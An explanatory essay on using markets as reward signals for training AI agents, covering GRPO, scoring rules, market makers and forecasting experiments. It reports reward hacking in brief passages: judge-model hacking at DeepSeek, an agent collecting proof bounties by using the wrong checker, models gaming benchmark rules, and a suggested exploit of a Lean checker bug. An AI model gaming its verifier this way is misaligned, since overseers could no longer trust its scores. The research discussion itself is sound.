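# Using a market as a reward signal for AI agents: its limits, and how to keep a verifier from distorting the task

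## How a market can grade an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on a user's behalf, for example by searching the web, writing and running code, or placing orders. Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score (the reward), and then changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The verifier is whatever turns an attempt into a score. It can be a set of software tests, a proof checker, a second model that acts as judge, or the attempt's eventual outcome.

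A market can also grade an AI agent. It can score a trading agent by its profit or loss, a forecasting agent by how close its probability is to the current betting price, and an agent that sells its work by whether people buy it. Each method produces a score without anyone having to write an answer key, which is a large part of the appeal.

### Learning from a score

A standard way to train a language model on scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model receives one question and writes a whole group of answers to it, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier scores each answer. The training program then works out each answer's advantage, meaning its distance from the group's average, counted in standard deviations:

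Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. To limit the damage from a single odd batch, the method caps the size of each step, and some versions also penalize drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

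Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes a hard question on which a model writes 31 wrong answers and one right one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is about 0.03, the right answer has an advantage of about +5.6, and each wrong one has about −0.2. The one success therefore changes the model much more than any single failure does. Older methods needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves about 40% of the memory, according to Levy.

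If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. The formula also removes scale, so profits of $1, $2 and $3 produce exactly the same advantages as profits of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. It usefully subtracts whatever the answers have in common, so if 16 trading decisions all face the same rising market, the shared gain drops out. But luck specific to one bet remains, and profits that differ only by chance yield advantages as large as profits that differ by merit.

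### Why mathematics and code came first

DeepSeek's best-known use of GRPO took its scores from fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the company trained on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The model had to give mathematical answers in a set format so that a program could compare them with the known solutions, while a compiler and test cases checked its code. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

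Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that suit it: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games with a winner. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule for why such domains advance first. In what Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks "verifiable" into five properties:

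- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely;
- the check ranks solutions by degree.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, whereas anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but it takes years to find out whether it helps people. The "law" is an observation about which benchmarks AI has solved, not a measured relation, but it fits what happened with mathematics and code.

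A check that is easy to run can still be unreliable. A program may pass every test and still be wrong on an input that nobody tested. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* treats this as the one remaining way for RLVR to fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality", and that training on human preferences is still necessary for subjective tasks.

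Most paid work is open-ended, closer to the diet than to the sudoku. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains that no single deterministic test covers an open-ended request, because many answers are acceptable and an answer can satisfy one part of the request but miss another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. Models fell short of people on one of the judgment tasks, scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)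 describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

More training on mathematics does not seem to close the gap. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) compared training with a verifier and training with a reward model (a model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer), using both kinds of prompt. Both methods improved performance in mathematics and code. Gains on open-ended tasks needed the reward model, and with a verifier they levelled off whichever prompts were used. The experiments used small models and single replies, so they don't show whether the same is true of long agentic tasks.

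Developers could write more checks by hand, but that takes a lot of work. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every task to come with a program that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished one, and the instruction, set-up and program must all agree. Its developers eventually automated this work. A market provides a stream of scores that other people already produce for their own reasons. Forecasting is the obvious place to begin, because a question about the future has no answer on the day of the forecast but will have one later. Levy places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability".

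### Reading a price as a probability

A prediction market sells contracts on questions such as whether a given candidate will win an election. In the usual design, which Levy describes for sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a Yes share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 40 cents can then be read as a probability of 40%, because traders have an incentive to correct prices they think are wrong. A trader who puts the chance at 55% expects to collect 55 cents on average for a share that costs 40, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Fees, a long wait for the payout, or a shortage of traders with money to spend can keep the price away from the best available estimate.

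Grading a forecaster also requires a rule for comparing a stated probability with a result. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

The squaring matters. Suppose the true chance is p and the forecaster states x. The expected Brier score is

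p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the randomness of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The rest is smallest when x equals p, so the forecaster does best by stating its true belief. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Plain distance lacks this property: if a forecaster graded by it is asked whether a fair die will land on six, the best answer is 0%, because that is closest to the result five times out of six. Under the Brier score, the best answer is 1/6.

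The logarithmic score gives log x if the event happens and log(1 − x) if it does not, and it is proper too. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong loses 0.98 under the Brier score, close to the maximum of 1, but 4.6 under the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms, as in all the calculations here). At a stated 100%, the logarithmic loss is infinite. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) name both scores as the common choices for event questions.

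### Four scores taken from a market

**Profit reward** scores the agent by the money its trades make or lose. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a public competition in which the startup Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each per contest to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. xAI's Grok 4.20 finished with $11,060, according to ITC.ua's *По итогам года Grok 4.20 стал самым успешным ИИ-трейдером*. Its score is $11,060 − $10,000 = $1,060, a return of 10.6%.

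A raw return doesn't show how much risk the agent took. The usual correction is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above what a safe investment pays, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. If an agent averages 12% a year when safe bonds pay 4%, and its returns have a standard deviation of 16%, its ratio is (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. With a standard deviation of 40%, the ratio would be 0.2. Analysts usually state the ratio per year, and convert a daily ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. The ratio is nearly useless for short contests. If daily returns are independent, the yearly ratio estimated from ten trading days has a standard error of about 5, while investors would consider a steady ratio of 1 good.

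A **price reward** scores a stated probability by how close it is to the current market price. Levy trained small open models this way, with Polymarket prices as the target. If the market price is 70 cents and the agent gives a probability of 0.60, its reward under a squared rule is −(0.60 − 0.70)² = −0.01. The agent earns the highest reward by matching the price, even when it has evidence that the traders lack.

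**Outcome reward** scores a forecast after the question settles. Levy also tried this, using closed questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and giving the model Wikipedia articles as they stood on the date of the supposed forecast. An agent that says 0.60 receives −(1 − 0.60)² = −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it does not. A proper score favors honest forecasts only on average, though. If a fair die lands on six, an agent that gave six a 100% chance gets a perfect score, while an agent that gave the correct chance of 1/6 receives −0.69.

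Forecasting well and making money are also different skills, a distinction Xu and colleagues trace to the M6 forecasting competition. An agent that forecasts 60% when the price is 60 cents may be exactly right, but it has no reason to trade. An agent can also forecast almost everything else badly and still profit from a single mispriced contract.

**Sales reward** is what buyers, voters or token holders give for the agent's output. The nearest large example is Arena, a model leaderboard. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as crowdsourced and used at every major lab. Visitors enter a request, then compare and rate different models' outputs (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). In the simplest version of such a score, a model that wins 60 of 100 comparisons scores 0.60. Arena is a market only in a loose sense, because its voters pay nothing,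 and it ranks models instead of training them.

None of the four signals meets Wei's five properties as well as a unit test does. A price is available immediately for thousands of questions, but it is only as good as the traders behind it. An outcome is hard to dispute but may take months to arrive. Researchers avoid the wait by using past questions that settled after the model's training data ends, but they must then keep the model from finding the answers through a search tool. Profit can be measured exactly but depends heavily on luck. Votes and sales come quickly if there are enough customers, but customers may disagree about what is good.

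### How an order moves a price

An agent's trades change the price it trades at. The size of the change depends on the market's depth, meaning how much money other traders have ready to take the other side. In a thin market, one with very little trading, a small order is enough to shift the price.

Experimenters often replace the other side with a formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) of the economist Robin Hanson. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use it for markets in which ten language-model agents trade. An automatic market maker keeps count of the shares it has sold in each outcome, qᵢ, and calculates a total cost:

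C(q) = b · log( Σᵢ exp(qᵢ / b) )

A trader whose order changes the count from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. The prices therefore always add up to 1, and each extra share of an outcome costs more than the one before.

The constant b sets the market's depth. Suppose an agent buys 50 Yes shares, each paying $1 if the answer is Yes, in a Yes/No market that starts at 50%. With b = 100, the value Begin and colleagues chose, the agent pays about $28 and the price rises to 62%. With b = 1,000, the same order costs about $25 and raises the price only to 51%. With b = 10, it costs about $43 and raises the price above 99%.

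A market's resistance to manipulation depends on how much it costs to reach a given price. Moving Yes from 50% to 90% costs b · log 5, which is $161 at b = 100 and $16 at b = 10. Begin and colleagues' agents started with $100 each, so none could have paid $161 alone from its opening stake. A larger b makes the market deeper and harder to manipulate, but it also raises the sponsor's maximum loss, which in a two-outcome market is b · log 2, or about $69 at b = 100.

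LMSR is a proper scoring rule in the form of a market. A trader that moves the price of Yes from p to x, and holds the shares until the question settles, earns b · log(x/p) if the event happens and b · log((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it does not. This profit is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score, so the trader's expected profit is highest when x is the probability it actually assigns to the event. The trader is guaranteed to do best by reporting that probability only when it cares solely about profit in this market, and not when it also gains something elsewhere from the price itself.

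### Ranking finished agents, and training new ones

Alpha Arena used profit to rank existing models. Eight models competed in four contests, and six of the 32 results were profitable. The whole portfolio lost about a third of its capital. Trading styles varied widely even under the same prompt, with Grok 4.20 making 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen making 1,418, but a profit figure does not record this difference. If luck decides such a contest, the wrong model ranks first and readers are misled, but the models themselves do not change.

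Training on the same figure is riskier. GRPO would make the reasoning behind a lucky trade more likely, the next group of answers would come from the altered model, and thousands of rounds of selection would act on any gap between the score and the skill. DeepSeek saw this problem with judge models. It kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training because they are prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. It did use them on general requests for the later R1 model, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, having found that longer use may lead to hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the weakness as one that grows "as training progresses". This evidence concerns judge models, not markets, but the same problem can arise whenever an agent is trained to score well on a verifier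 that measures the task imperfectly.

In practice the two uses overlap. A developer who keeps whichever version does best on a public leaderboard is indirectly training on that leaderboard. IT之家 reports that AI developers found this year that their models could score highly by fitting a benchmark's rules without having the ability it was meant to test.

A market signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, such as sound investment, well-founded probabilities or good work. The score and performance on the task can improve together for a long time. They diverge when an easier way to raise the score becomes available, such as a bet that pays only in the present market, an order that shifts the price, or output that draws notice without being any better. When does pursuing the score stop serving the task, and can the verifier's design delay that?

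## The case for trusting the market price

People who trust the market price expect a high score to keep reflecting good performance on the task for longer than it would with other verifiers. JonLuca's 2026 essay, *Markets as the ultimate RL environment*, makes this case with few reservations. JonLuca starts by conceding that most practitioners at serious funds consider reinforcement learning too brittle for trading and too sensitive to how the developer designs the reward, but responds that a market already provides the reward.

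### Money as a ready-made reward

A developer who trains a self-driving car has to decide how many points to deduct for passing close to a curb and how many for braking sharply. A robot hand that earns points for partial progress in turning a cube may end up spinning its fingers uselessly. Researchers call this way of setting points reward shaping, and each choice risks rewarding the wrong thing. JonLuca argues that a market makes these choices unnecessary, because the agent did well if its account balance rose after allowing for risk.

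A developer who wants the reward to allow for risk still has to choose how. Suppose one agent averages 30% a year with a standard deviation of 60%, another averages 12% with a standard deviation of 10%, and safe bonds pay 4%. The first agent's Sharpe ratio is 0.43, and the second's is 0.80. Training on profit would favor the first kind of trader, while training on the Sharpe ratio would favor the second. The developer can measure success in money instead of inventing a unit, but still has to decide how much risk the user wants and over what period.

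Competition should also make simple exploits unprofitable without any action by the designer. An agent that trades on a price gap between two exchanges narrows the gap, and competitors who notice it take what is left. In a simulator, an agent can keep earning reward from a loophole until a programmer closes it. However, competition also reduces the profit from real skill. If rivals copy a sound strategy, its profit falls even though the agent trades as well as before, so a falling score may mean a worse agent or just a harder market. Competitors also correct only the errors they can profit from correcting.

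Tomorrow's prices can't be in a model's training data, though a benchmark's answers may be. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has models trade real money on live prediction markets because tests on old prices invite look-ahead bias, in which information from after the decision date slips into the test. This is a strong argument for testing on future events, and it supports outcome rewards as much as price rewards. In training, prices have the further advantage that they are available while a question is still open, when the model cannot already know the result.

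JonLuca writes that markets expose overfitting "instantly", but also that noise deeply obscures the signal. The second description fits trading profit better, since a Sharpe ratio from ten trading days reveals very little about overfitting.

### Scattered knowledge in one number

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that prices pool knowledge to *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the main problem of an economy is how to use knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no central authority could collect. Each person who buys or sells based on local knowledge shifts the price a little, and everyone else can respond to the new price without knowing why it changed.

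Levy cites a later version, the efficient market hypothesis of the economist Eugene Fama, which holds that prices reflect the information available. On that basis Levy treats prediction markets as the most accurate source of calibrated probabilities, ahead of polls and individual experts. (Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.)

Pooling traders' estimates reduces error most when their errors are independent. Suppose a price is the plain average of 100 traders' estimates, each typically off by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average is off by only 20/√100 = 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, because traders read the same news or copy each other, the average is off by about 10 points, and adding more traders hardly helps. A real price gives more weight to people who stake more, which helps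 if they are better informed. Xu and colleagues list herding among the faults of price targets, along with low liquidity and participants' mistakes. They describe choosing prices over outcomes as accepting bias to reduce noise.

JonLuca applies the idea to language models. Much text explains events after they happen, and a model can learn from it to sound right. Traders have to commit to an amount beforehand. A reporter can write that a company is exposed to China, but an investor must decide how much that exposure is worth. Training against prices should therefore favor beliefs that prove correct.

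JonLuca also admits that markets are "noisy, reflexive, manipulated, path-dependent, and often wrong". Reflexive means that prices alter what they are meant to measure, as when a falling share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. JonLuca accepts these flaws, without discussing them further, because such a public signal is rare. That may be reasonable for an investor, but an agent that learned perfectly from prices would make the traders' mistakes too.

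### Markets built for the purpose

A designer can try to avoid these faults by building a market inside the computer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, follow the idea from John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985 to Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of 1999 and its successors. Many small agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid b to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward r that the step earns:

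winner's wealth ← wealth − b + r

previous agent's wealth ← wealth + b

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5, a checker bids 8, and the finished answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from the executor, a profit of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 8 from the checker, also a profit of 3. The checker pays 8 and collects the 10, a profit of 2. The planner and the executor earn money for useful preparation, even though only the last step brought in a reward.

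Qi and colleagues built such an economy from language-model agents that share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts. The system makes altered copies of rich agents and replaces any agent whose wealth falls below zero. On a set of mathematics problems, agents restricted to short outputs went from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The mean across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) scored working alone without restrictions.

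On questions about company filings, the system's mean score beat the single agent's, 52.5% to 45.0%. The mean fell by 4.5 points without the auction and by 26.5 without the revision of failed agents. Selection therefore seems to have contributed more than bidding, which is unsurprising because the system sets each newcomer's bid just above its highest rival's. Such a bid contains no estimate of what the step being bid on is worth, so the price pools little scattered knowledge.

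In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of this kind made up of small Gemini models recovered 82% of the accuracy gain that a larger Gemini model offers, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost. Such a market still needs a verifier. The 10 in the example has to come from an answer key or some other outside measurement, and if that check accepts a wrong answer, the money flows back to every agent that helped produce it.

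Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that people could replace the outside check. These "consumers" would bid for the states of the world they want, and agents would earn money by bringing those states about. Because people can bid for different things, the designer does not have to merge their preferences into one formula beforehand. They hope such a market would serve its consumers better than real markets do, because many real market failures stem from transaction costs, hidden information and harm to outsiders, and a designer can remove some of these when writing the rules.

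The weakness of the market price as a reward is that people pay for what looks good to them, so an agent may gain as much from a persuasive label as from a good product. To address this, *reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses* proposes having the model sell information to human raters who have a problem to solve, and using its profit as the reward. Information is hard to sell because a buyer who inspects it already has it, but a second language model can shop on the rater's behalf. It reads the offer, decides whether to buy, and keeps no memory of anything it declines. It can also buy more information to help it judge what it is offered. For example, one seller might offer the fact that only 5 of 1,000 appliances failed in a test, and another might offer the industry average of 1 in 1,000, which shows that the first result is worse than average.

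This works only if some rival seller knows the missing fact and the buyer can see why it matters. If all the sellers are copies of one model, or the buyers share a blind spot, the misleading claim still sells. The post points out that purchases also leak information, because people are more likely to pay for evidence that Bigfoot exists than for evidence that it doesn't. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh add that trying out large numbers of agents is slow compared with ordinary neural-network training, that storing them takes memory, and that the theory of when these markets settle on good behavior is unfinished. Neither proposal has been tested with real buyers yet.

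### Bounties and profits in mathematics

Theorem proving is a convenient place to try market rewards, since a proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct. In *Agent Hunt*, Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban (2026) had four AI agents turn about 200 pages of a topology textbook into computer-checked proofs. Each theorem carried a bounty in play money, and an agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty. Together the four agents wrote about 39,000 lines a day, or about 10,000 each. A single agent working on an earlier part of the book wrote roughly 7,000 a day, though Brown and colleagues call the comparison rough.

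A language model, not the market, set the opening bounties by estimating the effort at $100 an hour. It misjudged the exercises, which have no printed proof to go by. One agent wrote 800 lines for a bounty of 10 tokens. Another took a bounty by completing a rival's nearly finished proof of 3,716 lines, which the rival had not reserved. The agent that wrote the 800 lines also collected bounties for wrong theorems because it ran the wrong version of the checker, so its balance rose while the mathematics got worse. Competition among the agents did not correct this, and the organizers had to reset the balance by hand and tighten the rules.

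That experiment used bounties to direct models that were already trained. Ahuja (2025), in *Agora*, wants to use a market to train them. Agents on Agora trade assets whose value depends on how a shared library of proofs develops, so helpful contributions should earn money. Ahuja openly treats profit as a proxy for skill at mathematical exploration, and expects the test to stay hard because the community will demand more as models improve. Another forum member asked what would happen if an agent exploited a known bug in the proof checker Lean. Ahuja agreed that the existing protection was weak, and raised the possibility of paying reviewer agents to catch cheats.

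*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents* (Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, ICML 2026) presents an experiment in which communities of agents learn from market profits and losses. Market signals also coordinate the agents, which is usually done by a hand-built program. The preliminary results concern whether selection produces more profitable populations, not whether it produces better mathematics. A community could grow richer if its members paid each other for easy lemmas, so the number of hard theorems it proves with a fixed amount of computing would be a better measure of its mathematical ability.

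### Levy's experiments

Levy tested the market price directly as a training target, first asking how much noise hurts a model that sees only outcomes, never the true probability. Levy trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, in three ways on grade-school word problems with answers between 25 and 75.

- **True number:** the model's score depended on how close its answer was to the correct one.
- **Coin flip:** the program treated the correct answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin. If the answer was 60, the target became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise.
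- **Format only:** the model earned points just for writing its answer in the required form.

Levy then measured the share of correct answers, which was about 0.75 with the true number, 0.675 with format only and 0.65 with the coin flip. Repeated coin-flip runs had a standard deviation of 0.025. Levy concludes that noisy feedback was usually worse than none, but the coin-flip result was only one standard deviation below the format-only result, so "no better than none" is a safer reading. The gap between the true number and the coin flip is clearer, at four standard deviations. The analogy also favors prices, because the target in the best version was exactly right, whereas a market price is an estimate.

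For the main experiment, Levy used the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a choice that favors well-informed prices. Each question came with a short news summary from a search model made by Perplexity. The reward was the negative cross-entropy, which for a market price q and a forecast p is

q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

Scores closer to zero are better, and Levy capped the loss on any question at 5. The models went through the questions once, writing 16 answers to each, and the last 128 questions served as the validation set. Levy ran each model size twice and reports these averages:

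| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training | −0.62 | |
| Always answering 50% (calculated from the formula) | −0.693 | |

After two to three hours of training on a single processor, Levy's small models came closer to the market price than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken it. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* lists Gemini 3 and GPT-5 among the models behind the most successful tournament entries. It also reports that reinforcement learning significantly improves gpt-oss-120b, an open model far larger than Levy's.

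The table's last row, a program that answers 50% to everything, is a more important comparison than Claude. It scores −0.693 whatever the prices are. Claude barely beats it, and all the Qwen models started well below it, because the scoring heavily penalizes confident answers on the wrong side. The Qwen models could have made much of their gain just by avoiding extreme answers. A better constant might do as well as the trained models. If the average price was 15 cents, always answering 15% would score −0.42, level with the 1.5B model. Levy reports no such baseline. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing this kind of training with a simple correction applied to the forecasts afterwards, since training may otherwise get credit for removing a distortion that the correction would also have removed.

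The trained models did use the summaries, which sometimes made their predictions worse. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025. The summary contained the false claim that it had been, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Levy suspects that thin summaries limited all the models, because the larger ones ended up no closer to the market price than the smallest. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved significantly more than the small models did.

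Two runs per model size are too few to settle the point about size. The two 7B runs have a standard deviation of 0.275, which implies final scores of about −0.21 and −0.60. The second is close to Claude's score. In the text, Levy gives a narrower range of −0.3 to −0.48 for all the runs.

### Agreement with the market, or accuracy about the world

Levy measured the trained models against the same market prices they were trained to match, so the gain shows closer agreement with the market. Suppose a contract costs 70 cents and the true chance is 60%. On Levy's measure, where higher is better, a 60% forecast scores −0.632 and a 70% forecast scores −0.611. If the same formula used the results of many such events instead of the price, the averages would be −0.673 and −0.696, and the 60% forecast would score higher.

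If prices are as accurate as Levy believes, large differences of this kind are rare, and agreement with the price is a fair substitute for accuracy. But the experiment relies on the assumption that prices are accurate, so it can't be evidence that they are. Many of the 512 questions must have settled by now, and scoring the old forecasts against the results would show whether training improved them.

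Levy added several limitations in a note dated 25 October 2026. One was that the validation questions, though new to the models, were not separated in time from the training questions. A busy event often has several related markets, so a price learned on one could help with another. Levy regrets this and says, without giving figures, that separating questions in time has not affected results in later experience.

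Levy also found that the market price, or a figure close to it, had leaked into eight of 1,024 summaries, including four in the runs shown in the table. With losses capped at 5, those four could change an average over 512 questions by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. If all four fell among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be 0.16. The smallest gap between a trained model's average and Claude's is larger, about 0.2, and Claude read the same summaries, so leaked prices do not explain the result.

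The last limitation affects Levy's claim that prices are a better training signal than outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that GRPO makes forecasts overconfident when outcomes are random, because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60% and a group has just two answers, 60% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% answer does better by 0.15 if the event happens and worse by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the 60% answer is better on average. After the division, the 90% answer's advantage is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the difference in scores. The event happens six times out of ten, so the 90% answer's average advantage is +0.2 and training makes it more likely.

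In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec measured a calibration error of 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Price rewards avoid this bias because the answer closest to the price always earns the highest reward. The bias therefore hurt Levy's outcome-trained models but not the price-trained ones, and it probably affected the coin-flip arithmetic test as well.

It can't be the whole explanation, because it pushes forecasts towards the extremes, whereas Levy's outcome-trained models ended up answering 50% to every question. Those models also worked on different questions from the price-trained ones and had to look up old Wikipedia articles for themselves, so Levy never compared prices and outcomes on equal terms. A later post, apparently also by Levy, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, calls learning from noisy results "a solved problem". If that is right,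 prices lose much of their advantage as a training target.

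## The case for paying on outcomes instead of prices

Levy's price reward works only if traders are usually right, while an outcome reward doesn't depend on that. Its supporters use a market for its clearly worded questions and for a price to compare finished forecasts with, and they reward the agent based on what actually happens. An agent that trains on enough events should then learn the true probabilities even where prices are wrong. But each event gives only a yes or a no, which is a very noisy measurement of a probability.

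### When outcomes overtake prices

Suppose traders overvalue contracts on one class of question, such as whether a bill will pass by a deadline, so that contracts with a true chance of 50% cost 55 cents. An agent that learns from prices will answer 55%. Its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, and more prices don't reduce it, because they are all too high. An agent that learns from outcomes in effect estimates the share of bills that pass. One outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of n independent outcomes has a variance of 0.25/n. That falls to 0.0025 at n = 100, so with more than 100 outcomes, the agent that learns from outcomes has the lower expected squared error.

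For a true chance p and a shared price error d, the break-even number is

n = p(1 − p) / d²

At even odds, it takes outcomes from 625 questions to correct a price error of 2 points, and from 2,500 to correct an error of 1 point. Levy's 512 questions would have been too few to correct a 2-point bias, even if they had all belonged to one class. Prices are hard to improve on when they are accurate or similar questions are scarce.

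The calculation assumes that the events are independent. If a single election decides the fate of many bills, their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of ρ between any two outcomes, the variance of the average is 0.25 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never drops below 0.25ρ. At ρ = 0.01 this minimum is 0.0025, which equals the squared error of a price that is 5 points off, so the average outcome never becomes more accurate than that price. A developer therefore needs many unrelated events rather than a thousand questions about one election.

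A second drawback of outcome rewards is that they arrive only after a question settles. Training on questions that have already settled avoids the delay, but the answers are hard to hide from an agent that can search the live web. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) prevents this by using training questions that settle only after training ends, so no search can find the answers. But then there are no outcomes to score the agent on during training, so the reward has to come from a rubric, a written list of criteria.

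It is also hard to tell from an outcome which steps helped and which hurt. The agent may run a dozen searches and write pages of reasoning, but it gets a single reward for all of it. GRPO computes an advantage from that reward and applies it to every word of the answer. If an agent misreads a poll and happens to land on the right side, training reinforces the misreading along with the rest.

### Training on settled questions

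Benjamin Turtel and others at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own software for generating forecasting questions, have published much of the work on outcome rewards. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, began with rankings. Two 14-billion-parameter models each wrote pairs of forecasts for settled Polymarket questions and were then trained to prefer the one closer to the actual result. The researchers also trained control copies on randomized rankings. The Brier score of Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 0.221 to 0.200, against 0.214 for its control. DeepSeek-R1 14B improved from 0.212 to 0.197, while its control stayed at 0.212. Most of the gain therefore came from the results, and little from the extra exposure to news.

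Later that year, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used the Brier score as the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained DeepSeek-R1 14B on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a larger run, on another 100,000 generated by software. Each question came with news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes led the model to memorize the outcomes.

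Settled questions can give away their answers in subtle ways. If a developer in June collects settled questions about whether a minister will resign this year, all of them will have settled as yes, since a no has to wait until December. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions originally due to close before they assembled the set. They also had another model flag news items that contained information from after the forecast date. The test covered 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates later than the last training result:

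| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The same model after outcome training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap, across ten groups of forecasts, between the stated probability and how often the events happened. The small model did better than o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, on both measures. Its lead in Brier score was modest, though. A second version, trained with a modified GRPO, scored 0.192, which was not significantly better than o1. The market did much better than all of them.

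The trained model could still have made money. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had it buy one share on every question, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, at a cent above the quoted price to cover costs. It gained $52 on the $433 it spent, a 12% return, while o1 gained $39. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model did no better than chance on questions priced closer to 0% or 100%.

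Luck alone is unlikely to explain the $52 profit. The market's Brier score of 0.151 is roughly the variance of the profit on one share, so 1,265 independent bets would have a standard deviation of about √(1,265 × 0.151) = $14. The profit is nearly four times that, though the standard deviation would be larger if some of the questions were related. A greater reason for doubt is that every model in the test made money, including the untrained one. They may all have benefited from stale quotes in quiet markets, at prices a real buyer could not have gotten.

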